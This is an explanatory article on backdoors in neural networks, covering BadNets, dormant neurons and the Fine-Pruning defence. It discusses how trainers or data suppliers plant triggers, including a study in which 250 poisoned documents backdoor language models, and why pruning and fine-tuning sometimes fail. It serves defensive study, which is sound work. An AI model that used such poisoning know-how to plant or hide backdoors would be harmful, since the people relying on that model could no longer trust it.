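# Backdoors in neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs

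## What is a backdoor, and what is a dormant neuron?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network behaves as its user expects. Some researchers call backdoors trojans. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example, a classifier of American street signs that recognised stop signs correctly unless they carried a special sticker, which made it classify them as speed limit signs.

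Gu and colleagues also found that the trigger activated neurons that were inactive on ordinary inputs. If a backdoor sits in such neurons, deleting them might remove it, and an auditor who ignores inactive neurons would skip the ones that contain it. Both conclusions depend on what "dormant" means, and researchers use the word in more than one way.

### Layers, weights and the ReLU

An image classifier takes in pixel values as a long list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. To get that number, the neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a simple non-linear function, the activation function. In symbols:

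a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

Here a_i is the list of activations in layer i, w_i and b_i are the layer's weights and biases, and φ is the activation function. The input is a_0. The last layer produces a probability for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. A person chooses the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the function φ. Training then adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers on a set of labelled examples come close to the correct ones.

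The most important activation function here is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. It outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input through unchanged, so ReLU(−3) = 0 and ReLU(3) = 3. A ReLU neuron therefore works like a detector with a threshold. If its bias is strongly negative, the weighted sum of its inputs must be large for the neuron to output anything above zero. While its output is zero, the neuron adds nothing to the next layer, however large its outgoing weights are.

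Convolutional networks are the usual design for images. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights slides across the whole image and produces a map of activations called a channel. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which turned the 2017 observation into a defence, counts each output channel as one neuron, so deleting a neuron from such a layer means removing a whole channel.

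### Two numbers that describe a backdoor

Gu and colleagues formalize the attacker's problem. A user obtains a network from someone else and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples the user has kept back. The attacker's network must pass this check but answer differently from an honest network on any input with a secret property, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker, a pair of sunglasses, a noise in a recording or a phrase in a piece of text.

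Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs (those without the trigger) that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one specific wrong answer, this is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the chosen class. When any wrong answer will do, Liu and colleagues define the rate as 1 − A_backdoor / A_clean, where A_backdoor is the accuracy on triggered inputs and A_clean is the accuracy on clean inputs.

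They reproduced three earlier attacks, and the figures give a feel for what a working backdoor looks like:

| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | a pair of sunglasses | 97.8% | 100% |
| Spoken digits | a noise pattern | 99% | 77% |
| Traffic signs | a Post-it note | 85% | 99.2% |

The last row uses the formula for untargeted attacks, so it is not quite comparable with the other two. It implies that the network classified fewer than 1% of the triggered signs correctly. A backdoor can be a problem even if it doesn't work every time, as the spoken-digit row shows.

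Both measures also apply to models that write text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German after a trigger. Their clean accuracy was the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in English, and their attack success rate was the share of triggered outputs that switched. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a phrase that resembles the trigger but isn't it.

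### Who can plant one, and why clean tests miss it

The most powerful attacker is an outside trainer. Training is expensive, so a user may send the data and the network's design to a cloud service and get back trained weights. The trainer can add examples, alter labels, change the training procedure or set weights by hand. Liu and colleagues deliberately assumed this attacker because a defence that works against it should also work against weaker ones.

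A supplier of data has much less control, but a surprisingly small number of poisoned documents may be enough. Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned documents into the training text of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights and biases), which they trained from scratch. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is a crude behaviour, chosen because it is easy to measure during training, so subtler backdoors may require a different number of documents. Still, language-model developers collect much of their text from the public web, where nobody vouches for each page.

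The remaining route is to distribute weights that already contain a backdoor. Many users download a trained model and adapt it to their own task, and the backdoor can persist through that process. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining a backdoored classifier of American signs to recognise Swedish ones. The backdoor survived, and the trigger cut accuracy by 25% on average. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists all of these routes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It warns that organisations may not be able to audit a model's weights as they can audit open-source software.

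A test on clean data misses the backdoor because it contains no trigger. The attacker has aimed for normal accuracy on exactly this kind of input, so a larger validation set of the same kind only measures that accuracy more precisely. The trigger is also unlikely to appear by accident. NIST's definition of a trojan requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation, because a common one would damage the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of model even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

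The user does have the network and a supply of clean inputs. Running those inputs through the network and recording which neurons respond takes little compute. Neurons that show little or no response to them are called dormant.

### Three meanings of "dormant"

"Dormant" can also describe a whole backdoor rather than a neuron. Li, Wang and colleagues use it this way in *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), for a backdoor that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it a little further on new data. Across five image datasets, their trigger worked on under 1% of inputs before fine-tuning and over 99% after. A backdoor of this type could be in neurons that are active on clean inputs or in neurons that are inactive on them.

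Under one definition, stated by Liu and colleagues, a neuron is active if its output is above zero and dormant if its output is exactly zero. This describes a neuron on a single input. To call a neuron dormant in general, one has to add that its output is zero on every input in some collection.

Their defence, though, ranks neurons by average activation over clean validation data, which is a looser notion of dormancy. A neuron that outputs 100 on one input in ten thousand and zero on the rest has an average of 0.01, so it would rank as more dormant than a neuron that always outputs 0.05. Yet it may determine the model's answer on that one input.

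Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) defined the averaged version precisely in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which studies why networks that learn by trial and error gradually lose the ability to learn new things. They compute each neuron's mean absolute activation over a distribution of inputs D, then divide it by the average of those means across the layer. A neuron is τ-dormant if this score is at or below a threshold τ. Most of their experiments used τ = 0.1, so a dormant neuron was at most a tenth as active as its layer's average. With τ = 0, a neuron is dormant only if it is silent on D.

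The number of neurons counted as dormant in a network depends on the cutoff and on how activation is measured. Sokar and colleagues point out that resetting neurons with a score of zero leaves the network's output unchanged, while resetting those under a small positive threshold changes it slightly. The output is unchanged only on inputs like those in D, however, and a neuron that responds only to a trigger would also score zero on those inputs. Other researchers skip the division by the layer average. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) uses a fixed cutoff on the absolute activation, with 0.00001 as its example.

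In the third sense, a neuron is dormant if removing it barely changes the predictions on clean inputs, whatever its activation. Call such a neuron low-effect. A neuron that outputs exactly zero on clean inputs is low-effect on them, since removing it just sets its output to zero. But a neuron can also be strongly active all the time and still have little effect, because its outgoing weights are tiny or because other neurons duplicate its work. Engineers were removing low-effect neurons to save computation well before anyone thought of doing so as a defence.

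In language models, channels can have little effect on the output without being silent. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that skip the 70% of channels with the smallest values in one type of layer. In most of these models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, rose by less than 3%. The skipped channels are chosen again for each piece of text, so the result does not show that the same 70% could always be skipped.

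### Smooth functions and probe sets

The ReLU outputs exact zeros, but many networks no longer use it. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), the ReLU and its variants remain dominant in convolutional networks, while large language models tend to use smoother functions such as GELU and Swish. The most common form of Swish is SiLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) always lies between 0 and 1. SiLU approaches zero for very negative inputs, with SiLU(−1) about −0.27 and SiLU(−5) about −0.03, but it equals zero only at z = 0.

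In a network of this kind, almost no neurons meet the strict definition, because activations cluster near zero without reaching it. The investigator therefore has to choose a cutoff. Positive and negative activations can also cancel in a plain average, which the definition by Sokar and colleagues avoids by using absolute values.

Whichever meaning one picks, a neuron is dormant only relative to the inputs on which someone measured it. An auditor's collection of such inputs is the probe set. If a harmless neuron responds to one clean input in ten thousand, a probe set of 1,000 random clean inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none that activate it, and the neuron will then look dead. Similarly, a neuron that responds to snow will look dead on photographs taken in summer. A neuron that is dormant on a given set of clean inputs may be called clean-dormant.

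### A network with three neurons

A very small network makes the definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which both lie between 0 and 1, and x2 is 0 on every clean input. It has three neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(2·x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1.5)

The score is 4·h1 − 10·h2 + 10·h3 − 2. A positive score means class A, and anything else means class B.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score | Class |
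|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | B |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | A |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −8.4 | B |

On clean inputs, h2 receives −1 and h3 receives at most −0.5, so both output zero and the score is 4·x1 − 2. If the correct rule is "class A when x1 is above 0.5", the network's clean accuracy is 100%. Setting x2 to 1 changes the score to 4·x1 − 12, which is at most −8, so every input goes to class B. For an attacker who wants class B, the attack success rate is 100%.

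On clean inputs, h2 and h3 are both dormant in all three senses. Each outputs exactly zero, each has an average of zero, and removing either one changes no clean prediction. Their outgoing weights are also the same size. But only h2 carries a backdoor. Fixing its output at zero brings the score for the input (0.9, 1) back to 1.6 and returns it to class A, while doing the same to h3 leaves the score at −8.4. Measuring activations on clean inputs could not have distinguished the two neurons, or shown whether any permitted input could activate either of them.

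If we replace the ReLU with SiLU and keep the same weights, h2 outputs about −0.27 on every clean input, and h3 outputs between −0.28 and −0.19. A search for neurons that output exactly zero would miss both, although h2 still rises to 0.73 when x2 is 1.

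## Where did the first experiments find the trigger response?

Gu and colleagues first considered a design with two networks side by side, one to classify the input and one to look for the trigger. A final layer switches to the attacker's answer whenever the second network finds the trigger. No attacker could use this design, because the user chooses the number of layers and neurons and an extra network would reveal the attack immediately. The attacker can change only the weights, so the experiments tested whether training could fit the trigger detector into a network of ordinary size. After finding that it could, Gu and colleagues looked for the detector inside the network.

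### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues started with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, where every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. A copy trained without a backdoor classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. They tried two triggers: a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner was dark in every clean image.

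In the first version of the attack, the network had to read one particular digit as another whenever the trigger was present. A separate network was trained for each of the 90 possible pairs. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and for some pairs it was slightly below. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The second version was harder because the network had to recognise the digit in a triggered image and then answer with the next digit up. Average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honest network, and the backdoor failed on 0.56% of triggered images.

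Gu and colleagues then plotted the weights of the first layer's 16 filters (the small grids that slide across the image) for two networks with the harder backdoor, one for each trigger. In both, some filters appeared to specialise in detecting the trigger.

This was a judgement based on how the weights looked. Gu and colleagues did not report how strongly these filters responded to clean images, and there is reason to doubt that they were silent. A filter that detects a bright pixel in the corner also slides over the digit's bright strokes. Unless its other weights cancel out the strokes, it will respond to almost every clean image. The MNIST experiment therefore found what looks like a trigger detector in the first layer, but didn't establish that it was dormant on clean inputs.

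### Traffic signs

The evidence about activations comes from the second experiment, which used Faster-RCNN, a network that finds objects in a photograph and then classifies them. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

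One attack made the network classify between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs, depending on the sticker. Another made the network choose a wrong class at random for signs bearing the yellow square. That network classified 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. Its accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues visualised the filters of these networks and found none dedicated to detecting the trigger. They suggested this was because the signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. The network may therefore build up its detection of the trigger over several layers, starting from edges and patches of colour.

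They had more success in the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels. For the network with the random wrong answers, they averaged the layer's activations over clean images and over triggered images, then plotted both averages and their difference. Three groups of neurons stood out. Gu and colleagues wrote that these neurons were active if and only if the trigger was present, and that the trigger did not affect the others.

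That claim is stronger than the plot can support. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so an average of exactly zero would prove that a neuron did not activate on any image. But a reader can't tell exactly zero from a small value on a colour scale that runs to about 50, and a neuron with a low average may still activate strongly on a few images.

The claim about the other neurons is also doubtful. In the 2019 journal version of the paper by Gu and colleagues, the colour scale of the difference plot appears to extend down to about −20. If so, the trigger lowered the average activation of some neurons, so part of the response was reduced activity in neurons that clean images activate.

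The plots also lack a control, because Gu and colleagues showed activations only for the backdoored network. Putting the yellow square on the signs affected the honest network too, lowering its accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. Some of the difference between the two plots may therefore be a response to an unfamiliar object, which any network might show.

### The same neurons on Swedish signs

When Gu and colleagues adapted the backdoored American network to Swedish signs, they kept the convolutional layers unchanged and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch on clean images. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from an original without the backdoor. With the sticker present, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

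The neurons that had responded to the trigger on American signs also responded to it on Swedish signs. This is not very surprising, because the retraining did not change the convolutional layers, so these neurons computed exactly the same function as before. The new findings were that ordinary Swedish signs also left them inactive on average, and that the sticker still activated them on an unfamiliar kind of sign.

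If these neurons respond only to the trigger, amplifying them should strengthen the backdoor and barely change clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues tested this by multiplying the neurons' input weights by a factor k and repeating the retraining on Swedish data for each value of k.

| k | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
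| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

At k = 100, accuracy on triggered signs was half of what it had been. This is stronger evidence than the activation plots because changing the neurons changed the size of the backdoor's effect. The plots show only that the activity of those neurons is correlated with the trigger.

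Gu and colleagues' headline 25% drop comes from the network with k = 20, not the unmodified one.

Clean accuracy fell more than predicted. Gu and colleagues reported a 3% drop at k = 20 in their text, but their table shows a drop of 6.6 points at k = 20 and 15.5 points at k = 100.

Clean accuracy fell with every increase in k, so at least some of the amplified neurons were active on clean Swedish images after the multiplication. If they had all been silent on those images, the retrained layers would have received the same inputs whatever the value of k, and clean accuracy would have varied only by chance.

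The neurons may have been silent before the multiplication. Multiplying both the input weights and the bias of a ReLU neuron by k multiplies its output by k, so a silent neuron stays silent. Gu and colleagues mention multiplying the input weights but don't mention the bias. If the bias stayed the same, a neuron with a negative bias would need a weighted sum only 1/k as large, under its original weights, to fire.

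The three-neuron network from the previous section shows the effect. Its neuron h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1.5) is silent on every clean input, but doubling its input weights turns it into ReLU(2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1.5), which outputs 0.3 on the clean input (0.9, 0). The trigger neuron h2 = ReLU(2·x2 − 1) stays silent on clean inputs however large k is, because x2 is 0 on all of them.

The clean loss therefore has two possible explanations. The neurons may have had small outputs on clean photographs, which the multiplication made large. Or they may have had no output but been close enough to their thresholds for the multiplication to activate them. The experiment can't distinguish between these, but in both cases clean photographs were already giving the neurons some positive input, which a pure trigger detector would not receive.

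### Faces and spoken digits

In 2018, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the sunglasses and noise backdoors described earlier, so it was not just a quirk of the traffic-sign attack. Other research groups had designed both attacks, but the replication was not fully independent because two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2017 study.

Liu and colleagues collected 100 images of each of 1,283 people, trained the face network on 90% of the images and kept the rest for testing. They averaged the activations in its last convolutional layer separately for clean faces and faces with the sunglasses, and a set of neurons stood out only in the plot for faces with the sunglasses. They reported the same finding for spoken digits, though they printed only the face plot. The speech network was AlexNet, a design for images, applied to pictures of the sound's frequencies over time.

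All of the activation evidence from 2017 and 2018 consists of averages in the last convolutional layer of small image and speech networks. Neither team reported how many clean inputs activated each neuron. Liu and colleagues note that late convolutional layers encode features sparsely, meaning that each feature activates only a few neurons. In such a layer, a neuron for any rare feature would look quiet on most images, whether or not the feature was a trigger. Liu and colleagues also caution that they tested only convolutional networks with ReLUs and couldn't be sure their defence would work on other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common for text.

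Gu and colleagues had suggested that a user might inspect the parts of a network that never activate during validation. Liu and colleagues went further and deleted the least active neurons, which weakened the backdoor in all three of their networks.

### Spare capacity

Liu and colleagues use spare capacity to explain why the trigger response ends up in neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. The network learns the backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary task, so they infer that it had room to learn more. On their account, the attack takes over neurons that the ordinary task doesn't need and uses them to recognise the trigger.

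The first step is sound, since a network that performs both tasks must have had the capacity for both. But the second step doesn't follow, because that capacity need not come from idle neurons. Neurons already used for one task can also contribute to another.

The backdoor still works if we delete h2 from the three-neuron network and change h1 from ReLU(x1) to ReLU(x1 − x2). On clean inputs x2 is 0, so h1 and the score are the same as before. When x2 is 1, x1 − x2 is at most 0, so h1 outputs zero, the score is −2, and the network assigns every input to class B. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate are both still 100%. No neuron in this network fires only for the trigger, which works by switching off h1, the neuron that clean inputs use.

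Liu and colleagues noted that a backdoor could also use neurons that clean inputs activate, either by suppressing them or by depending on how strongly they fire, since a ReLU's output has no upper limit. Later work found such overlap in practice. For example, *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes filters that serve both the clean task and the backdoor.

Manoj and Blum (2021) formalize the idea of spare capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They consider a learner that chooses from a fixed set of binary classifiers, and an attacker who adds triggered, mislabelled examples to the training data. Their measure, memorization capacity, is roughly the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the learner could label in any way while still agreeing with the correct classifier on clean data. They prove that a successful attack exists exactly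 when this number is at least one for the triggered inputs.

Their definition refers only to which functions the learner can represent, so it applies even to a linear classifier, which has no hidden neurons. If clean data with d input values occupy only s dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least d − s. In the small example above, clean inputs lie on the line x2 = 0, so d is 2 and s is 1. The score 4·x1 − 10·x2 − 2 has the same backdoor without a hidden layer.

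Manoj and Blum also give a case where the capacity is zero. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin and the clean data fill a convex region around the origin, the attacker has no unused direction.

One of their theorems describes something close to dormant neurons. It shows that an attack succeeds if some features are zero on all clean data and a trigger makes at least one of them non-zero without disturbing the features that matter for the ordinary task. But this condition is only sufficient, and the theorem fixes the features before training, whereas a neural network learns its own. In the MNIST experiment, the dark corner of the input image was a feature of this kind. Training determines whether the later layers keep that signal in separate neurons or mix it with the signal from the digit.

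*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) presents a more recent theory that doesn't start from leftover capacity. It compares networks whose internal features barely change during training with networks that learn new features. The trigger strength needed for a successful attack scales as π^(−1/2) in the first kind and π^(−1/4) in the second, where π is the poisoned share of the training data. If that share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must become 100 times stronger in the first kind of network but only 10 times stronger in the second. Learning new features makes networks useful, but it also makes them easier to attack. An attacker can use these scaling laws to decide how strong a trigger to use, but the laws don't predict which neurons will detect it.

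### Trojan regions as hyperplanes

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, offer a geometric explanation. They write a triggered image as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the clean image, t holds the trigger's pixel values, m is a mask that is 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For any x, the covered pixels have the values in t, and the other pixels can have any values.

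The set of all such images is flat because it consists of every point at which certain coordinates have fixed values. Wang and colleagues call it a hyperplane, though strictly it is one only if the trigger fixes a single number. A larger trigger gives a flat set of lower dimension. They prove that if a backdoor works on 100% of triggered inputs and no other trigger activates it, then the network has exactly one trojan region, which is this flat set.

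The proof depends on the definition of a trigger and doesn't refer to the inside of the network, so the theorem would also hold for a lookup table. In the three-neuron example, the flat set is the line x2 = 1. Both versions of the network assign class B to every point on it, although just one of them has a neuron that fires only for the trigger. Neither version meets the theorem's second condition, because x2 = 0.9 also activates the backdoor.

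Wang and colleagues also argue that the trigger pushes many neurons onto the positive side of the ReLU. A ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero, so if a layer's neurons all stay on one side, the layer behaves like a linear function, which easily produces flat regions.

To support this, Wang and colleagues trained an honest and a backdoored network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and plotted the neurons' values just before the ReLU. Only the backdoored network on triggered images showed values concentrated on the positive side. This looks like the 2017 finding but can't confirm it, because they trained the backdoored network with a method that guarantees that only certain neurons contain the backdoor. The plot shows how those neurons behaved, but gives little evidence of where ordinary poisoning would have put the response.

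During training, their defence flags neurons whose value before the ReLU is at or above zero on nearly all the training data, which is almost the opposite of dormant. A neuron that fired only for the trigger would fire on about 5% of the data in their standard setting, so the defence would miss it. The defence still cut the average attack success rate from 93.34% to 1.91%. But it also discards training examples that look poisoned and continues training without them, so this result doesn't establish that the flagged neurons contained the backdoor.

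## Does removing dormant neurons remove the backdoor?

Pruning dormant neurons mostly removed the backdoors in the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested in 2018. The backdoors weakened before ordinary accuracy fell much, and a short round of training on clean data afterwards weakened them further. In later tests, the method still removed some backdoors triggered by a small patch but failed against several other kinds.

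### The pruning defence, step by step

The defender needs only the network and some labelled clean inputs. They don't need to know the trigger, or even whether there is a backdoor. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Rank these neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
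3. Delete the lowest-ranked neuron that remains, by fixing its output at zero, and measure clean accuracy again.
4. Repeat step 3 until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where removing a neuron has a larger effect on the network's behaviour because the encoding is sparse. The defence therefore does not remove trigger detectors in earlier layers, such as the filters Gu and colleagues saw in the first layer of their digit network. It can still block a detector's signal if the signal must pass through neurons in the last convolutional layer that only the trigger activates.

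The procedure is cheap. It involves no training, and anyone who plans to use the network must be able to run it anyway.

### Three phases

Liu and colleagues saw clean accuracy and attack success change in roughly three phases as they deleted neurons. The lowest-ranked neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so deleting them changed neither measure. The next neurons responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so deleting them lowered attack success while clean accuracy held. The deletions then reached neurons the network needs for clean inputs, and the defender stopped when clean accuracy dropped.

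The three-neuron network from earlier goes through the same phases. Suppose x1 is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 on clean inputs. Then h1 has an average activation of 0.5, while h2 (the trigger neuron) and h3 (the harmless silent one) both average zero, so they tie in the ranking, below h1. Attack success in the table covers only triggered inputs that belong in class A, since class B is the attacker's target.

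| Neurons deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| h3 | 100% | 100% |
| h3 and h2 | 100% | 0% |
| h3, h2 and h1 | 50% | 100% |

Deleting h2 before h3 would remove the backdoor one step sooner and lead to the same final network. In the last row, the network has no neurons left and answers B to every input, so attack success returns to 100% even though the trigger no longer has any effect. The attack success rate therefore means little once a network is badly damaged.

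### Where the backdoor collapsed

In the real networks, attack success stayed high until Liu and colleagues had deleted between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer, depending on the network, and then it dropped sharply. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point.

A defender cannot see this drop, because measuring attack success requires triggered inputs and the defender has none. They can see only clean accuracy, and must use it to guess when to stop. Liu and colleagues stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, with these results:

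| Task | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% |

They described the pruned networks as "immune to backdoor attacks". That description fits the face network, but the trigger still worked on about one in eight spoken digits.

The stopping rule relies on clean accuracy starting to fall only after the backdoor neurons have been removed. This held in all three networks, but it fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the ordinary task. Liu and colleagues built such an attack, and it defeated pruning when pruning was the only defense.

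A limit on overall accuracy can also miss serious damage to individual classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* that if one of C equally common classes loses δ points of accuracy, overall accuracy falls by only δ/C, and gains in other classes can hide the loss completely. In their example, a later repair method raised the overall accuracy of a backdoored 100-class classifier by 0.72 points, while the worst-affected class lost at least 24 points.

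The 2018 face network had 1,283 classes, one for each person. A 4-point loss in accuracy could mean that the network recognised everyone slightly less well, or that it no longer recognised about 51 people at all. Pruning by average activation makes uneven loss more likely, because a neuron that responds to only a few people has a low average.

### Why fine-tuning alone can fail

A defender might fine-tune the network on clean data without pruning it. Fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights and uses a small learning rate, so the weights change only slightly at each step. Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning AlexNet took less than an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

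They also gave an argument for why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the network's error. Consider a ReLU neuron with input weights w, bias b and output h = ReLU(z), where z = w·x + b. Suppose that it adds v·h to the network's score s, and that L is the error on one example. The gradients are

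∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂s) · v · 1[z > 0] · x

∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂s) · v · 1[z > 0]

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂s) · h

The term 1[z > 0] equals 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. If the neuron is silent on an example, z is negative and h is 0, so all three gradients are zero. If it is silent on every clean example, fine-tuning on those examples never changes its weights. In the three-neuron network, z for h2 is −1 on every clean input, so fine-tuning leaves h2's weights as the attacker set them.

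The argument requires the neuron to output exactly zero on every clean input, which a low average activation does not guarantee. A single clean example that activates the neuron is enough to produce a gradient. The argument also depends on the ReLU. With SiLU, h2's output is never quite zero on clean inputs, so its outgoing weight would receive a gradient every time the network made an error.

Weight decay changes the conclusion too. This common addition to training shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. When the gradient is zero, t steps of plain gradient descent multiply a weight by

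(1 − ηλ)^t

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. During the attacker's training, poisoned examples keep the trigger neuron's weights large. During clean fine-tuning nothing does, so the weights slowly fade.

At ordinary settings, though, the fading is slow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.0005, a silent neuron's weights shrink by 1% over 2,000 steps, which is about 100 passes through 2,500 images in batches of 128. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, increases the shrinkage to about 10% at its usual setting of 0.9.

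Shrinking all of h2's weights by 10%, including its bias and its outgoing weight, changes its contribution to the score from −10 to −8.1 when x2 is 1. The score of the input (0.9, 1) rises from −8.4 to −6.5, so it still goes to class B. The weights would have to shrink by more than 60% before this input returned to class A, which would take about nine times as many steps of weight decay as the 10% reduction. Weight decay would eventually remove the backdoor, but a brief round of fine-tuning is usually too short for that.

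### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning compared

Fine-pruning combines the two methods. The defender first prunes the network and then fine-tunes what remains. Pruning deletes the silent neurons that fine-tuning cannot change, and fine-tuning recovers the clean accuracy that pruning has cost. Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning alone with fine-pruning on the same three backdoors:

| Task | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning |
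|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The spoken-digit and traffic-sign results fit the gradient argument fairly well. Fine-tuning alone left much of the backdoor in place, and pruning before fine-tuning removed much more of it. For spoken digits, pruning and then fine-tuning also did better than pruning alone, which left attack success at 13%.

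The traffic-sign figure makes fine-pruning look less effective than it was. After fine-pruning, the network classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly. The formula for untargeted attacks gives even a network with no backdoor an "attack success rate" above zero, and for the yellow square in the 2017 experiments that rate is about 9%.

The gradient argument does not explain the face result, in which fine-tuning alone reduced attack success from 100% to 0%.

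One possible explanation is that some clean faces activated the backdoor neurons strongly enough for training to change them.

Fine-tuning may instead have left the backdoor neurons alone and changed the rest of the network. Earlier layers determine what a neuron receives, and later layers determine how much its output affects the score. In the three-neuron network, suppose fine-tuning multiplies the weight on h1 and the final constant by seven. The score becomes 28·h1 − 10·h2 + 10·h3 − 14. Every clean input keeps its class, and training favours such a change because it increases confidence in the correct answers. The triggered input (0.9, 1) now scores 1.2 and returns to class A, although h2 has not changed.

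Liu and colleagues did not report how the weights of the backdoor neurons changed, so we can't tell from their results which of these explanations is right. But the face network shows that a backdoor in neurons with low average activation can be vulnerable to fine-tuning alone.

Liu and colleagues did not claim that their defense is guaranteed to work. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and an attacker could look for weights that already perform well on clean data and that further training would adjust only slightly, leaving the backdoor intact. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that such weights exist. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would amount to training the network from scratch, but they left open how much a defender would need.

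### Newer tests on image models

Fine-pruning has become a standard point of comparison for new defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that it was the third most popular baseline. Over 73% of the defences had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs. Much of what researchers know about fine-pruning therefore comes from tests on small images, run by people who were proposing a rival method and had little reason to tune fine-pruning carefully.

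*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) gave each defence that needed clean data 1% of the clean training images. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from nearly 100% to 60% and clean accuracy from about 93% to 84%. The small-patch backdoor still worked on 25% of triggered images. Fine-pruning was less effective on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, where average attack success fell only from 97% to 89% and the small-patch backdoor still worked on 94% of triggered images.

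Both pruning and fine-tuning depend on the amount of clean data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the defender has 500 images. A neuron that helps with rare clean inputs may look dormant on so few images, and fine-tuning has little data for repairing the damage from pruning it.

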